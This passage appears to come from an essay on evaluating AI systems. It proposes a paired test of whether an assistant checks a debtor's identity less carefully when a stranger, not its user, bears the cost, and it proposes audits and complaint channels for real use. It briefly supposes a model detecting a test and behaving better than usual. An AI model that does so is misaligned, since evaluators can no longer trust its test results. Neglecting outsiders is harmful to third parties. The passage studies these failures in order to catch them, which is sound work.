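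A direct test would give a model two versions of a task that differ only in who pays for a mistake. Suppose an assistant is collecting a debt and has found a J. Smith who is probably the debtor. A letter to the wrong J. Smith would cost the user $500 in one version and the stranger $500 in the other. If the model checked the address 80 percent of the time in the first version and 60 percent in the second, it would be giving outsiders less weight than its user. About 1,000 runs of each version would be enough to reliably detect a gap of five percentage points.

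A model might detect such a test and behave better than usual, so developers would also need evidence from real use. Michigan eventually reviewed all of its unchallenged fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. Developers could hardly review every task, but they could take a random sample of those that affected outsiders and have people check them for unreported mistakes. They could also give non-users a way to complain, and publish how many complaints they received, how many were correct and how long each correction took. The wrong J. Smith may not know which company's model wrote to him, so the letter would have to include the company's name.
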